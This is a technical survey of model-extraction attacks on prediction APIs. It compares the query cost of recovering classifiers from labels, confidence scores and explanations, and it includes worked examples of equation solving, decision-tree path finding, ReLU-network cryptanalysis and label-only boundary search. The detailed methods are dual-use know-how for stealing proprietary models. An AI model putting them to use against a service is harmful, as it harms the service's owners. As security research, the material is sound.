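# Query efficiency of model extraction: labels, confidence scores and explanations compared

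## What model extraction is and how its cost in queries is measured

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but not look inside. The attacker sends the model inputs, records the outputs and builds a second model that behaves the same way. Most research on the subject concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, loan approved or denied, or one of ten handwritten digits. The classifier being copied is called the target, and the copy is called the surrogate. A query is one input sent to the target, together with the output it returns.

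Model extraction usually targets a prediction service, where a company keeps a trained classifier on its own servers and lets customers send inputs over the internet, often for a fee per prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five such platforms. On two of them, Google's and BigML's, customers could train a model and charge other customers to use it. Amazon and Google did not let customers download even the models they had trained themselves.

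Those fees are one motive for copying. Anyone who expects to need more predictions than the number of queries required for extraction saves money by extracting the model first. Another motive is to prepare further attacks. A spammer can test messages on a copy of a spam filter, unobserved, until one gets through, and a copy can also help an attacker infer things about the training data. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call these motives theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that predicts correctly, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants one that reproduces the target's predictions, including its mistakes.

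### Agreement with the target

Let f(x) be the class that the target predicts for an input x, and g(x) the class that the surrogate predicts. The label agreement of the two, over some distribution D of inputs, is the probability that they predict the same class:

agreement = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], with x drawn from D

In practice, an evaluator draws a finite set of inputs and reports the share on which the predicted classes match, which papers often call fidelity. Accuracy replaces the target's prediction in the formula above with the true class y, giving Pr[ g(x) = y ].

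If the target classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, a surrogate that repeats all of its answers has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy. A surrogate that corrects the target's ten mistakes but gets five other inputs wrong has a higher accuracy, 95%, but only 85% agreement, because it differs from the target on fifteen inputs. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, since they agree wherever both are right, and on at most 1 − |a − b|, since they differ wherever exactly one is right. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy can therefore agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs, and a study that reports only the surrogate's accuracy doesn't show where in that range its agreement falls.

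Agreement also depends on D, sometimes heavily. Tramèr and colleagues report it for two distributions. Test agreement uses held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Uniform agreement uses inputs drawn evenly from the whole feature space, and 10,000 draws gave a stable estimate. For a small neural network that predicts race from US census records, their surrogate had 98.17% test agreement and 94.32% uniform agreement after 1,112 queries. Jagielski and colleagues found a much wider gap on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Their surrogates matched the target on 93.4% of test pictures but only 60.2% of uniformly random ones.

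The gap arises because the surrogate and target disagree only between their decision boundaries, the places where each model's predicted class changes. If the target separates the classes with a wide margin, few real examples fall near its boundary, so a slightly misplaced copy of that boundary changes almost no predictions on test data. Tramèr and colleagues offer this explanation for the gap in their own logistic models. Uniform draws, by contrast, land between the boundaries in proportion to the volume there. The effect is stronger with images, because real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A uniformly random picture is static, and ordinary training does not push two networks to classify static the same way.

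Uniform agreement can also be higher than test agreement. One attack in the same 2016 study, on a decision tree that detects spam, reached 100% uniform agreement but only 87.20% test agreement. A tree divides the feature space into boxes, and the boxes the attack got wrong must have been too small for uniform draws to hit, even though they contained about an eighth of the real emails.

A thief who will use the copy on ordinary data can rely on test agreement. Someone who claims functional equivalence, meaning the same class on every possible input, needs more evidence, because a copy can agree well on test data and still be wrong on whole branches of a tree that no test input reaches. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) measured agreement on both test data and 3,000 uniform draws and saw the same trends in each, so the two measures do not always diverge. Even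 perfect agreement on uniform draws does not prove equivalence. If 10,000 draws show no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

Two models can also agree on every label and have different parameters. A classifier computes a raw value for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. As *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out, multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same affine function to each, leaves every label unchanged. The study therefore reports label agreement separately from the accuracy of the recovered parameters.

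### What an answer can contain

Services differ in how much they return. A service may return only the predicted label, the label with its confidence score (the probability the target model assigns to that class), or the scores of all classes. Jagielski and colleagues also distinguish two other cases: returning the k highest scores, which falls between one score and all of them, and returning the logits, which goes beyond all the scores. With two classes, the top score determines the other. Four of the five platforms in the 2016 survey returned scores along with labels.

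Some services also return an explanation of why the target made its decision. Researchers call nearly all of these settings "black-box". *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, rightly criticises this usage, because the term covers both a service that returns only a label and one that returns a full gradient, and these give an attacker very different information.

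A gradient explanation is a vector with one entry per input feature. Each entry is the rate at which the target's output changes as that feature changes, with the others held fixed. For an image classifier, a service can display the vector as a heat map, called a saliency map, where the bright pixels are those that would change the output most.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that the target classifies differently. In its exact form, it is the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). For a refused loan, it shows the applicant a similar profile that the bank's model would have approved. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives an example from census data, in which the model predicts that a 33-year-old woman with an associate degree earns at most $50,000. Her counterfactual has a doctorate, a capital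 gain of $33,703 and a working week of 39 hours instead of 40, and is otherwise identical. Many tools search only approximately, or return several varied counterfactuals at once, so their counterfactuals need not lie close to the decision boundary.

LIME and SHAP both return feature-importance explanations, which give each feature a number for its part in a single prediction. LIME makes small changes to the input, records the target's outputs, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time and averages the change each makes to the output over all possible orders. These averages add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline prediction. Exact values take a lot of computation,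 so practical tools usually approximate them.

### A lower bound from counting

The content of an answer puts a floor under the number of queries. With c classes, a label has c possible values and carries at most log₂(c) bits: one bit for two classes, about ten for a thousand. A sequence of Q labels can take at most c^Q forms, so it can tell apart at most c^Q targets. If the target has k unknown parameters and the attacker wants b bits of each, then

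Q ≥ k · b / log₂(c)

Confidence scores can reveal more information per query than a label alone. The c scores add up to one, so only c − 1 of them are independent, and the number of digits returned limits how many bits each can hold. BigML returned five decimal places in 2016, which hold about 17 bits, and Amazon returned sixteen significant digits, which hold about 53. A label from a two-class model holds at most one bit, so one score could carry as much information as about 17 labels on BigML or 53 on Amazon.

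| Answer | Most it can carry, for c classes and d features | With 10 classes and 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| Label | log₂(c) bits | 3.3 bits |
| Label and top score | log₂(c) bits and 1 number | 3.3 bits and 1 number |
| All scores | c − 1 numbers | 9 numbers |
| Gradient of one output | d numbers | 784 numbers |
| One counterfactual | d numbers | 784 numbers |
| LIME or SHAP weights for one class | d numbers | 784 numbers |

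When answers consist of numbers, the minimum number of queries is the number of unknown parameters that affect the answers divided by the number of independent values in each answer. Softmax regression, the extension of logistic regression to several classes, has 530 parameters for five classes and 105 features. Adding the same affine function to all five logits doesn't change the scores, so only 424 parameters need to be recovered. Each answer supplies four independent values, because the five scores sum to one, so the minimum is 106 queries.

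Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) used the same reasoning in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* to show how many queries gradients could save. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units has dh + h weights. A gradient reveals about d numbers, so an attacker who sees gradients needs at least about h queries, while one who sees a single output value per query needs on the order of dh. With 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, that is about 100 queries compared with about 78,000.

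Some models need close to the minimum number of queries. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* proves that if a model's output depends analytically on r parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point, then 2r + 1 randomly chosen measurements distinguish any two parameter settings that measurement can distinguish at all. The measurements must be exact, with no rounding. Logistic models satisfy the analyticity condition, but networks built from ReLU units do not, because a ReLU outputs max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. The theorem guarantees only that the answers determine the parameters and does not give a method for computing them.

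Other models can take far more queries to extract than the minimum given by the counting argument, which assumes that every answer carries as much information as it can. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero everywhere except inside one box in the feature space, so almost every answer is the same zero. If k features confine the box and each can take p values, the box could be in any of p^k places, and a query that misses it rules out one of them. With four features and 8-bit pixels (p = 256), twelve hidden units are enough to build such a network, and finding the box can take 256⁴ queries, about 4.3 billion, even if the service returns logits.

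A stricter measure compares an attack's query count with the fewest queries any attack could use on the same target. Khouna and colleagues compare against an attacker who already knows the target and needs queries only to prove that the copy is right. They then ask by what factor a real attack can exceed that attacker's count. Such results exist for few kinds of model, and *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that many model classes still lack theoretical bounds on the queries needed for complete extraction.

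### Comparing answers fairly

An agreement figure means little without the number of queries used to reach it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which tests extraction with a budget of 500 queries, calls the budget "inseparable from the reported fidelity". An evaluator therefore has two sound ways to compare kinds of answer, either fixing the query budget and comparing the agreement each attack reaches, or fixing a level of agreement and comparing the number of queries each attack needs.

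Comparing agreement after a fixed number of queries can give a very different impression from comparing the number of queries needed to reach a fixed agreement, even on the same data. Suppose that after 1,000 queries an attack with scores has 98% agreement and an attack with labels has 97%. The scores then add one percentage point of agreement. If the attack with labels needs 8,000 queries to reach 98%, the scores reduce the number of queries by a factor of eight. Curves of agreement against queries usually flatten towards the top, so small differences in agreement there can correspond to large differences in the number of queries.

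Counting the queries needed to reach a fixed level of agreement doesn't work for attacks that never reach it. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's exact training set, but agreement on test pictures still stopped at about 93.4%, because chance elements in training led each network to a slightly different result. If they had required 95% agreement, that attack would have had no query count. Oksuz and colleagues recommend publishing both the whole curve and a comparison at fixed agreement.

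For explanations they add a further rule: the right baseline is the same attacker without the explanation. They write the contribution of an explanation as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is the measure of success, A the attacker, o the prediction that the service returns and e the explanation. K is what the attacker knows or holds beforehand, such as realistic inputs, and Q is the query budget. Everything except e must be the same on both sides. Many published attacks fail this test because they also change how queries are chosen or which surrogate architecture is used when they add the explanation, so any of these changes could have caused the gain.

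This rule is hard to follow because an algorithm designed to use gradients cannot run without them. The baseline therefore has to be a different algorithm, and a weak one makes the explanation look more useful than it is. The sensible baseline is the best known attack that uses the same labels or scores and has the same prior knowledge. It also matters whether the count is of requests or of model evaluations, since one request for a LIME explanation can make the service evaluate the target many times.

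### A two-feature example

A very small target makes these quantities concrete. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two classes, 0 and 1. It is a logistic classifier, which means that a linear function gives the log-odds of class 1, the logarithm of that class's probability divided by the probability of the other:

log-odds = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

The score for class 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), and the target predicts class 1 when the log-odds are positive. At (0, 0) the log-odds are 0.5, so a label-only service returns "1" and a service that returns scores gives 62.2% for class 1. At (−0.5, 0.5) the log-odds are −1, so the label is 0 and the score for class 1 is 26.9%. The decision boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, which crosses the square of possible inputs from (−0.75, −1) to (0.25, 1). Class 1 takes up 62.5% of the square, so a surrogate that always predicted class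 1 would already have 62.5% uniform agreement.

A surrogate with 0.4 in place of 0.5 has a boundary parallel to the true one, 0.05 further along the x₁ axis. The strip between the two boundaries covers 2.5% of the square, so uniform agreement is 97.5%, but test agreement is 100% if no real input falls in the strip. Another surrogate, with log-odds of 20x₁ − 10x₂ + 5, agrees with the target on every label, yet it gives class 1 a score of 99.3% at (0, 0).

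The attacker knows that the target is logistic and may query any point in the square, but does not know the three numbers 2, −1 and 0.5. Each score supplies one number, so the attacker needs at least three queries. Labels cannot reveal the common scale of the three numbers, which leaves two unknowns, the slope and the position of the boundary. Learning each of these to ten bits takes at least 20 labels. A gradient of the log-odds supplies two numbers, and a score returned with it supplies the third that the attacker needs. A counterfactual also supplies two numbers, the same as the number of unknowns in the boundary.

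## Extraction from confidence scores by solving for the parameters

The attacker chooses the input and often knows the formula that produces the confidence score, which leaves only the parameters to find. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treated each score as an equation in the unknown parameters and solved the equations. Where this works, the attacker recovers the target's own parameters instead of training an imitation on its answers.

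### Logistic regression

In a binary logistic regression with d features, the log-odds of class 1 are a linear function w·x + b of the input, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. Inverting the logistic function recovers the log-odds from the score p:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

The answer supplies p, so the left side is a known number, and the right side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 equations have exactly one solution unless the queries are degenerate. In a model with two features, for example, three queries are degenerate if they lie on a straight line. Randomly chosen queries are almost never degenerate. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

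In the two-feature example, three queries are enough:

| Query | Score for class 1 | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5, which are the target's parameters, including their common scale. The log-odds in the table come from the exact scores. An attacker who saw the scores only to the three decimals printed there would get w₁ = 2.000, w₂ = −0.996 and b = 0.498, and a surrogate with 99.94% uniform agreement.

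Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on logistic models trained on six data sets. It took 41 queries on average and at most 113, for a model trained on mushroom data with 112 features. Every surrogate predicted the same class as its target on all tested inputs, and their scores differed by less than 10⁻⁹. By the counting argument, no attack on these scores could use fewer queries. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set.

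### Several classes and small neural networks

Softmax regression computes a logit zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for each class i and gives that class the score e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms over all classes. Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations numerically by searching for the parameters that best reproduce the observed scores. This is much like training the model on the target's scores instead of true labels. A small penalty on large parameters ensures that there is only one minimum, so the search cannot end at a wrong one. With c classes the model has c(d + 1) parameters, and that many queries gave perfect agreement on every data set they tried. This took 260 queries on average, and 650 for a model of handwritten digits.

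Softmax models can in principle be copied with fewer. The logarithm of the ratio of two scores is

ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

which is linear in the parameters again. Each answer therefore yields c − 1 linear equations, and d + 1 queries are enough. For the census model with five classes and 105 features, this means 106 queries, the minimum that the counting argument gave. In the experiment, 265 queries brought the surrogate of that model to only 99.75% uniform agreement, a shortfall that probably comes from the numerical solver and not from a lack of information. A much larger target also needed far less than one query per parameter. It was a softmax model that recognises the faces of 40 people from 10,304 pixels, with 412,160 parameters, and 41,216 queries brought the surrogate's scores to within roughly 0.001 of the target's.

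A hidden layer removes this shortcut. The logits now depend on products of unknown weights, so taking logarithms no longer gives linear equations, and the numerical search can end in a local minimum that does not match the target. For the small census network of the previous section, which has 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, agreement rose with the budget as follows:

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Test agreement | Uniform agreement |
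|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Disagreement on test data falls most between one and two queries per parameter, from 1.32% to 0.11%. Judging only by the number of equations and unknowns, about 550 queries could be enough. With twice that number, the surrogate still misclassified one in eighteen uniformly random inputs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in searching for the parameters. The solver was fastest with the largest budget, taking 89 seconds with 11,125 queries and between 155 and 195 seconds with the smaller budgets.

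Across all the multiclass data sets, extracting networks with 20 hidden units took 5,410 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement. With ten times as many queries, 54,100 on average, the surrogates agreed with their targets on every tested input.

Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, compute their scores by comparing the input with stored training examples, so an attacker who solves for the parameters also solves for the examples. Tramèr and colleagues recovered approximate copies of the 20 images stored in a digit classifier by solving 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns.

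### Decision trees

Equation solving fails on decision trees. A tree sends each input through a series of tests, each with two or more outcomes, to a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score. The score reflects how the training examples in that leaf were distributed, so it does not vary smoothly with the input and gives no equation for the position of a split.

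If no two leaves in a decision tree share both label and score, the pair identifies the leaf, and the attacker can see whether two inputs reached the same one. The path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues starts from a random input and varies one feature at a time. For a numeric feature, it queries both ends of the range and, if the identifiers differ, repeatedly halves the interval until it has located every change. For a categorical feature, it tries each value.

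Suppose an input with size 50 and colour red reaches leaf 2. Setting the size to 0 leads to leaf 1, setting it to 100 leads to leaf 5, and the line search finds changes at 40 and 60. The attacker now knows that leaf 2 requires a size between 40 and 60, and also has inputs that reach two new leaves, from which the procedure starts again. Locating one threshold to a thousandth of the range takes about ten queries. For a tree with m leaves, n numeric features of range R, and q categorical features with k values each, the total is at most of the order of

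m · ( q·k + n·m·log₂(R/ε) )

where ε is the precision of the line search.

BigML also accepted inputs with features left blank. Its trees stop at the first test on a missing feature and return the label and score of that node, together with a list of the features involved. An attacker can therefore work from the top down. A completely blank input returns the root's identifier, and filling in one feature at a time shows which feature the root tests. Tramèr and colleagues ran both versions on trees that BigML's users had published, including these four:

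| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries and test agreement, complete inputs | Queries and test agreement, blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722; 100% | 1,150; 100% |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057; 100% | 29,609; 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652; 92.45% | 4,013; 100% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324; 87.20% | 21,808; 99.70% |

Both versions of the attack completely recovered the German Credit tree, which rates loan applicants, even though two of its leaves have the same identifier. Duplicates caused more trouble in the Steak Survey tree, which predicts how people like their steak cooked and has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. When two inputs differ in one feature and reach different leaves with the same identifier, the line search detects no change, so it misses the split and everything behind it. The attack used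 only 3,652 queries because it stopped after visiting a fraction of the leaves, and its uniform agreement was just 86.40%. Leaving features blank fixed the problem because it exposes the tree's inner nodes as well as its leaves.

### Exact recovery of ReLU networks

An attacker who sees the outputs of a ReLU network to enough digits can do better than a numerical search. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its logits are linear in the input except where a unit switches on or off and their slope changes abruptly. Jagielski and colleagues used these changes in slope to recover networks with one hidden layer from logits in 64-bit precision. Softmax scores of the same precision would also work, because the logarithm of the ratio of two scores is the difference between their logits, which is also piecewise linear.

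A network with a single hidden unit shows the main steps. Its output is 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), and the attacker varies x₁ while holding x₂ at 0. At x₁ = −1 the output is 0 with slope 0, and at x₁ = 1 it is 7.5 with slope 6. The attacker finds each slope with a second query a tiny step away. The two lines meet at x₁ = −0.25, where the kink should be, and one more query confirms that the output there is the predicted 0. If the prediction had failed, the interval would contain more than one kink, and the attacker would split it and try again. Bisection needs one step for each bit of precision, while intersecting the lines gives more than 20 bits from a handful of queries.

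At the kink, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in the direction of each feature. When the unit switches on, the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by −3 along x₂. The ratio of the second change to the first, −0.5, is also the ratio of the unit's two weights. In a larger network, the other units also contribute to the slope, but their contribution is the same on both sides of the kink, so it cancels out. The location of the kink then gives the constant, and the attacker recovers the unit as max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.25), correct up to a positive factor that the output weight absorbs.

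With many units, the attacker cannot tell from these differences on which side a unit is active. Jagielski and colleagues solved this by finding inputs at which every other hidden unit receives zero, then raising and lowering the value the remaining unit receives. Only one of the two movements changes the output. This method works only if the network has fewer hidden units than input features. Once the attacker has recovered the hidden layer, they can find the output layer by solving linear equations.

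For d features and h hidden units, the attack needs on the order of d·h queries, which is within a constant factor of the counting minimum. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it took about twelve queries per parameter. Extracting a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and one with 50,000 took about 600,000, both with 100% test agreement. At 100,000 parameters and 1.2 million queries, the surrogate differed from the target on two of 10,000 test images. The randomness in training that limits learned surrogates does not affect this attack.

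Numerical errors made roughly one slope estimate in 10,000 wrong. A single wrong weight leads to a wrong constant, which shifts that unit's output on every input. To correct this, Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered first-layer weights and trained the remaining parameters on data. For one network with 128 hidden units, this raised agreement with the target from 80% to 99.75%. With the same repair, a network of 400,000 parameters reached 99.31% agreement after about 4.8 million queries.

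The limit on the number of hidden units is not fundamental. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, proved that on the order of

h·d + h·log(1/δ)

queries recover a network with one hidden layer of any width, even if the attacker does not know the width. Here δ measures how far the network is from degenerate cases, such as two kinks that nearly coincide. Their proof avoids the question of which side is active with the identity max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z). A unit with the wrong orientation differs from the right one only by a linear function, so one extra linear term corrects all the orientations together. For two hidden layers they proved a polynomial bound, on the conditions that the first layer has no more units than there are features and that the second layer always responds to changes in its inputs. Most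 networks meet the second condition if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

These guarantees exclude degenerate networks because bisection can fail on them. In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) give an example with three units whose outputs cancel everywhere except in a short interval, a one-dimensional counterpart to the hidden box of the previous section. The slope is zero at both ends of the search range and usually at the midpoint, so bisection usually detects no change in slope and misses the interval. Their algorithm covers every network with one hidden layer in polynomial time, but only approximates the target's output on average over normally distributed inputs. Trained networks seem to be easier to extract than the worst case, since the exact attacks succeeded on them.

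Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended exact recovery to several hidden layers. Kinks from all layers appear along the same line, and the attacker does not know which layer each came from. The attack therefore treats every kink as if it came from the first layer. Kinks from the same first-layer unit then give the same weights, whereas kinks from deeper layers give results that do not match. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute the inputs to the second and repeat the procedure there. Errors grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues countered this by using each recovered layer to predict where its kinks lie, locating the true kinks nearby and solving again, which cut the relative error from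 about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵.

Their attack took about 3 million queries for a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, or 30 per parameter. Networks with two or three hidden layers took 92 to 334 queries per parameter, though they were far smaller, with 210 to 4,020 parameters. The hundredfold saving in queries that the paper claims applies to these deeper networks. For one with 210 parameters, the attack used 65,536 queries, while an earlier method by Rolnick and Körding used 4.2 million. For networks with a single hidden layer, it used about twice as many queries as the attack of Jagielski and colleagues but was far more precise. On a network of 25,120 parameters, it reduced the bound on the largest output error from about 23 to less than 10⁻⁸.

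Computation limited Carlini and colleagues' attack on wide layers. To find which side of each kink was active, the attack had to try all 2^h combinations in a layer of h units, though the number of queries grew only linearly. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a polynomial-time method and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. The old search would have had to try 2²⁵⁶ combinations in each layer, while the new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

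Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, the usual design for images, when the attacker does not know the architecture. A defence called TraintoDefend changes the training so that units have similar weights, which makes their kinks hard to sort. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats this defence by adapting how the attack groups its measurements.

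### Rounded scores

A service can round its scores, and the effect depends on how an attack uses them. For a logistic model, a small error e in a score p changes the log-odds by about e / (p(1 − p)). With scores rounded to two decimals, e is at most 0.005, so the log-odds can be off by up to 0.02 at p = 0.5 but by around 0.5 at p = 0.99. A score rounded to 1.00 gives no equation. An attacker who sees rounded scores should therefore query near the decision boundary, and can use surplus queries to average out the errors. In the two-feature example, even scores rounded to one decimal (0.6, 0.9 and 0.4) give a surrogate with 98.5% uniform agreement.

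Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect of rounding the confidence scores from their softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack, and BigML already returned five. Rounding to three or two decimals weakened it, but the surrogates still agreed with their targets far more closely than those from the best label-only attack with the same query budget.

Trees are more sensitive to rounding because it gives more leaves the same identifier. For two of the classification trees, IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance, the attack still worked with scores rounded to three decimals and lost agreement only at two. For the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, were unaffected because every leaf had a different prediction.

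Rounding the scores affects exact recovery of ReLU networks most. The attack computes slopes from the difference between the outputs at two inputs a short step apart. If the service rounds to five decimals, that difference can be wrong by 0.00001, which makes the slope wrong by up to 0.01 over a step of 0.001 and by up to 10 over a step of 0.000001. Longer steps reduce the error but are more likely to cross another kink, especially in networks with many units. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails if the service perturbs the scores or withholds some of them, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that theirs fails if the service adds noise or returns only labels.

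The attacks have since become less fragile. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses the outputs for all classes at once. When a single unit switches, the changes in slope of all outputs point in the same direction and differ only in size, so each output gives another noisy measurement of the same weights. Combining these measurements requires no extra queries, and it improved recovery most clearly in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits. Returning only labels would not be a complete defence, since *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovers ReLU networks from labels alone.

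### Unknown preprocessing and unknown model families

Equation solving also assumes that the attacker knows which values enter the formula, but services often transform the input first. Simple rescaling doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can solve for weights that include it. By default, however, Amazon's service divided each numeric feature into intervals that held equal numbers of training examples, then replaced the number with one indicator per interval. The score is then a step function of the original feature, so solving for one weight per feature gives the wrong model.

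Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the intervals as they had for decision trees, using line searches for the values where the score changed. Amazon set all of a blank feature's indicators to zero, so a query with only one feature filled in gave an equation with few unknowns. All the resulting surrogates matched their targets on every tested input, but the line searches used most of the queries. A two-feature model that would have needed 3 queries without the transformation took 278, and the census model of income, with 108 features, took 1,485 instead of 109. Tramèr and colleagues did not test transformations of text, such as word counts, or features built by combining others.

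An attacker who does not know the model's family can fit several candidate families to the answers and keep the one that best predicts held-out answers. If the queries do not depend on earlier answers, the same set works for every candidate, so trying more families takes more computation but no more queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to discover that Amazon used softmax regression, which its documentation did not state.

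The attacker can instead use a surrogate flexible enough to imitate any model family, but this takes more queries. For the five-class census model, an attacker who assumed softmax regression got a perfect copy with 530 queries. Tramèr and colleagues also fitted a neural network with 1,000 hidden units to the same target. With ten times as many queries, it reached only 99.5% agreement, and its scores were off by about 0.01.

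## Extraction from labels alone by searching for the decision boundary

Every input on the same side of the decision boundary gets the same label, so a label gives the attacker no equation to solve. The attacker gets precise information only from a change of label. If two inputs get different labels, the boundary passes somewhere between them, and label-only attacks narrow down where.

### The line search of Lowd and Meek

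Lowd and Meek published the standard attack on linear classifiers in 2005, in work on evading spam filters. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and queries the midpoint of the segment between them. The midpoint's label shows which half contains the boundary, and the attacker repeats the step on that half until the remaining interval is short enough. Each halving takes one query and adds one bit of precision to the boundary's estimated position. The attacker repeats the search along other directions until they have as many boundary points as features, then solves the linear equations w·x + b = 0 at those points.

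In the two-feature example, the attacker starts with three end points. The target returns 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at both (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so the boundary crosses each axis less than one unit from the origin. The search along x₁ then runs as follows:

| Query | Label | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | 0 | x₁ = −0.5 and 0 |
| (−0.25, 0) | 0 | x₁ = −0.25 and 0 |
| (−0.125, 0) | 1 | x₁ = −0.25 and −0.125 |
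| (−0.1875, 0) | 1 | x₁ = −0.25 and −0.1875 |
| six more | 1 each time | x₁ = −0.25 and −0.2490 |

Ten halvings on each axis and the three end points make 23 queries, which locate both crossings to within 0.001. The midpoints of the final intervals are x₁ = −0.2495 and x₂ = 0.4995. If the attacker sets b to 1, the equations give w₁ = 4.008 and w₂ = −2.002, almost exactly twice the target's parameters. Any other positive b would work equally well because label agreement does not depend on the scale. This surrogate has 99.98% uniform agreement. The search uses three more labels than the minimum of 20 given by the counting argument.

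When a model has many features, some axes will not cross the boundary within the permitted range. The attacker can then start from a known boundary point, step along the new feature and search for the boundary again along a feature known to affect the label. From (−0.25, 0), a step of 0.5 along x₂ moves the crossing by 0.25 along x₁, so the second weight is −0.5 times the first.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the Lowd-Meek attack on their binary logistic models. It needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as solving equations from confidence scores. Fifty halvings would locate a crossing to about fifteen decimal places, whereas ten were more than enough in the example. Much of the 50-fold difference may therefore come from locating crossings more precisely than label agreement requires.

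The attack works only on linear classifiers with two classes, though Tramèr and colleagues describe an extension to some support vector machines. Support vector machines place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples, often in a larger space of derived features. With a quadratic kernel, the derived features are squares and products of the original ones, and the boundary is linear in them, so the line search works in that space. The more common radial basis function (RBF) kernel has infinitely many derived features, so the method cannot be used. Lowd and Meek noted that their attack fails if the service converts categories into sets of 0/1 indicators, because the attacker then cannot query the values in between.

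### Retraining a surrogate on labels

An attacker can instead train a surrogate on the labels the target returns. Tramèr and colleagues compared three strategies for choosing which inputs to send. Uniform retraining uses random points from the feature space. Line-search retraining finds points near the target's boundary by bisection, as Lowd and Meek did, but trains a model on them instead of solving equations. Adaptive retraining divides the queries over several rounds. It first trains a surrogate on uniform points, then in each later round queries points where the current surrogate is least certain and retrains.

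The two-feature example shows why labels at uncertain points are more informative. A surrogate whose constant is 0.4 instead of the target's 0.5 disagrees with the target on 2.5% of the square, so about 39 in 40 uniform queries only confirm what the surrogate already predicts. A single query on the surrogate's boundary returns 1, from which the attacker learns that the boundary is in the wrong place and which way to move it.

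On the binary logistic models, adaptive retraining was the best of the three strategies. It reached more than 99% agreement with an average of 827 queries, about 20 per parameter. It also beat the Lowd-Meek attack on small query budgets, but Lowd-Meek did clearly better once the budget covered a line search in every direction. An unfinished Lowd-Meek attack leaves some weights unknown, while retraining produces a complete surrogate at any stage. Adaptive retraining also worked about equally well when the service itself converted categories to indicator variables.

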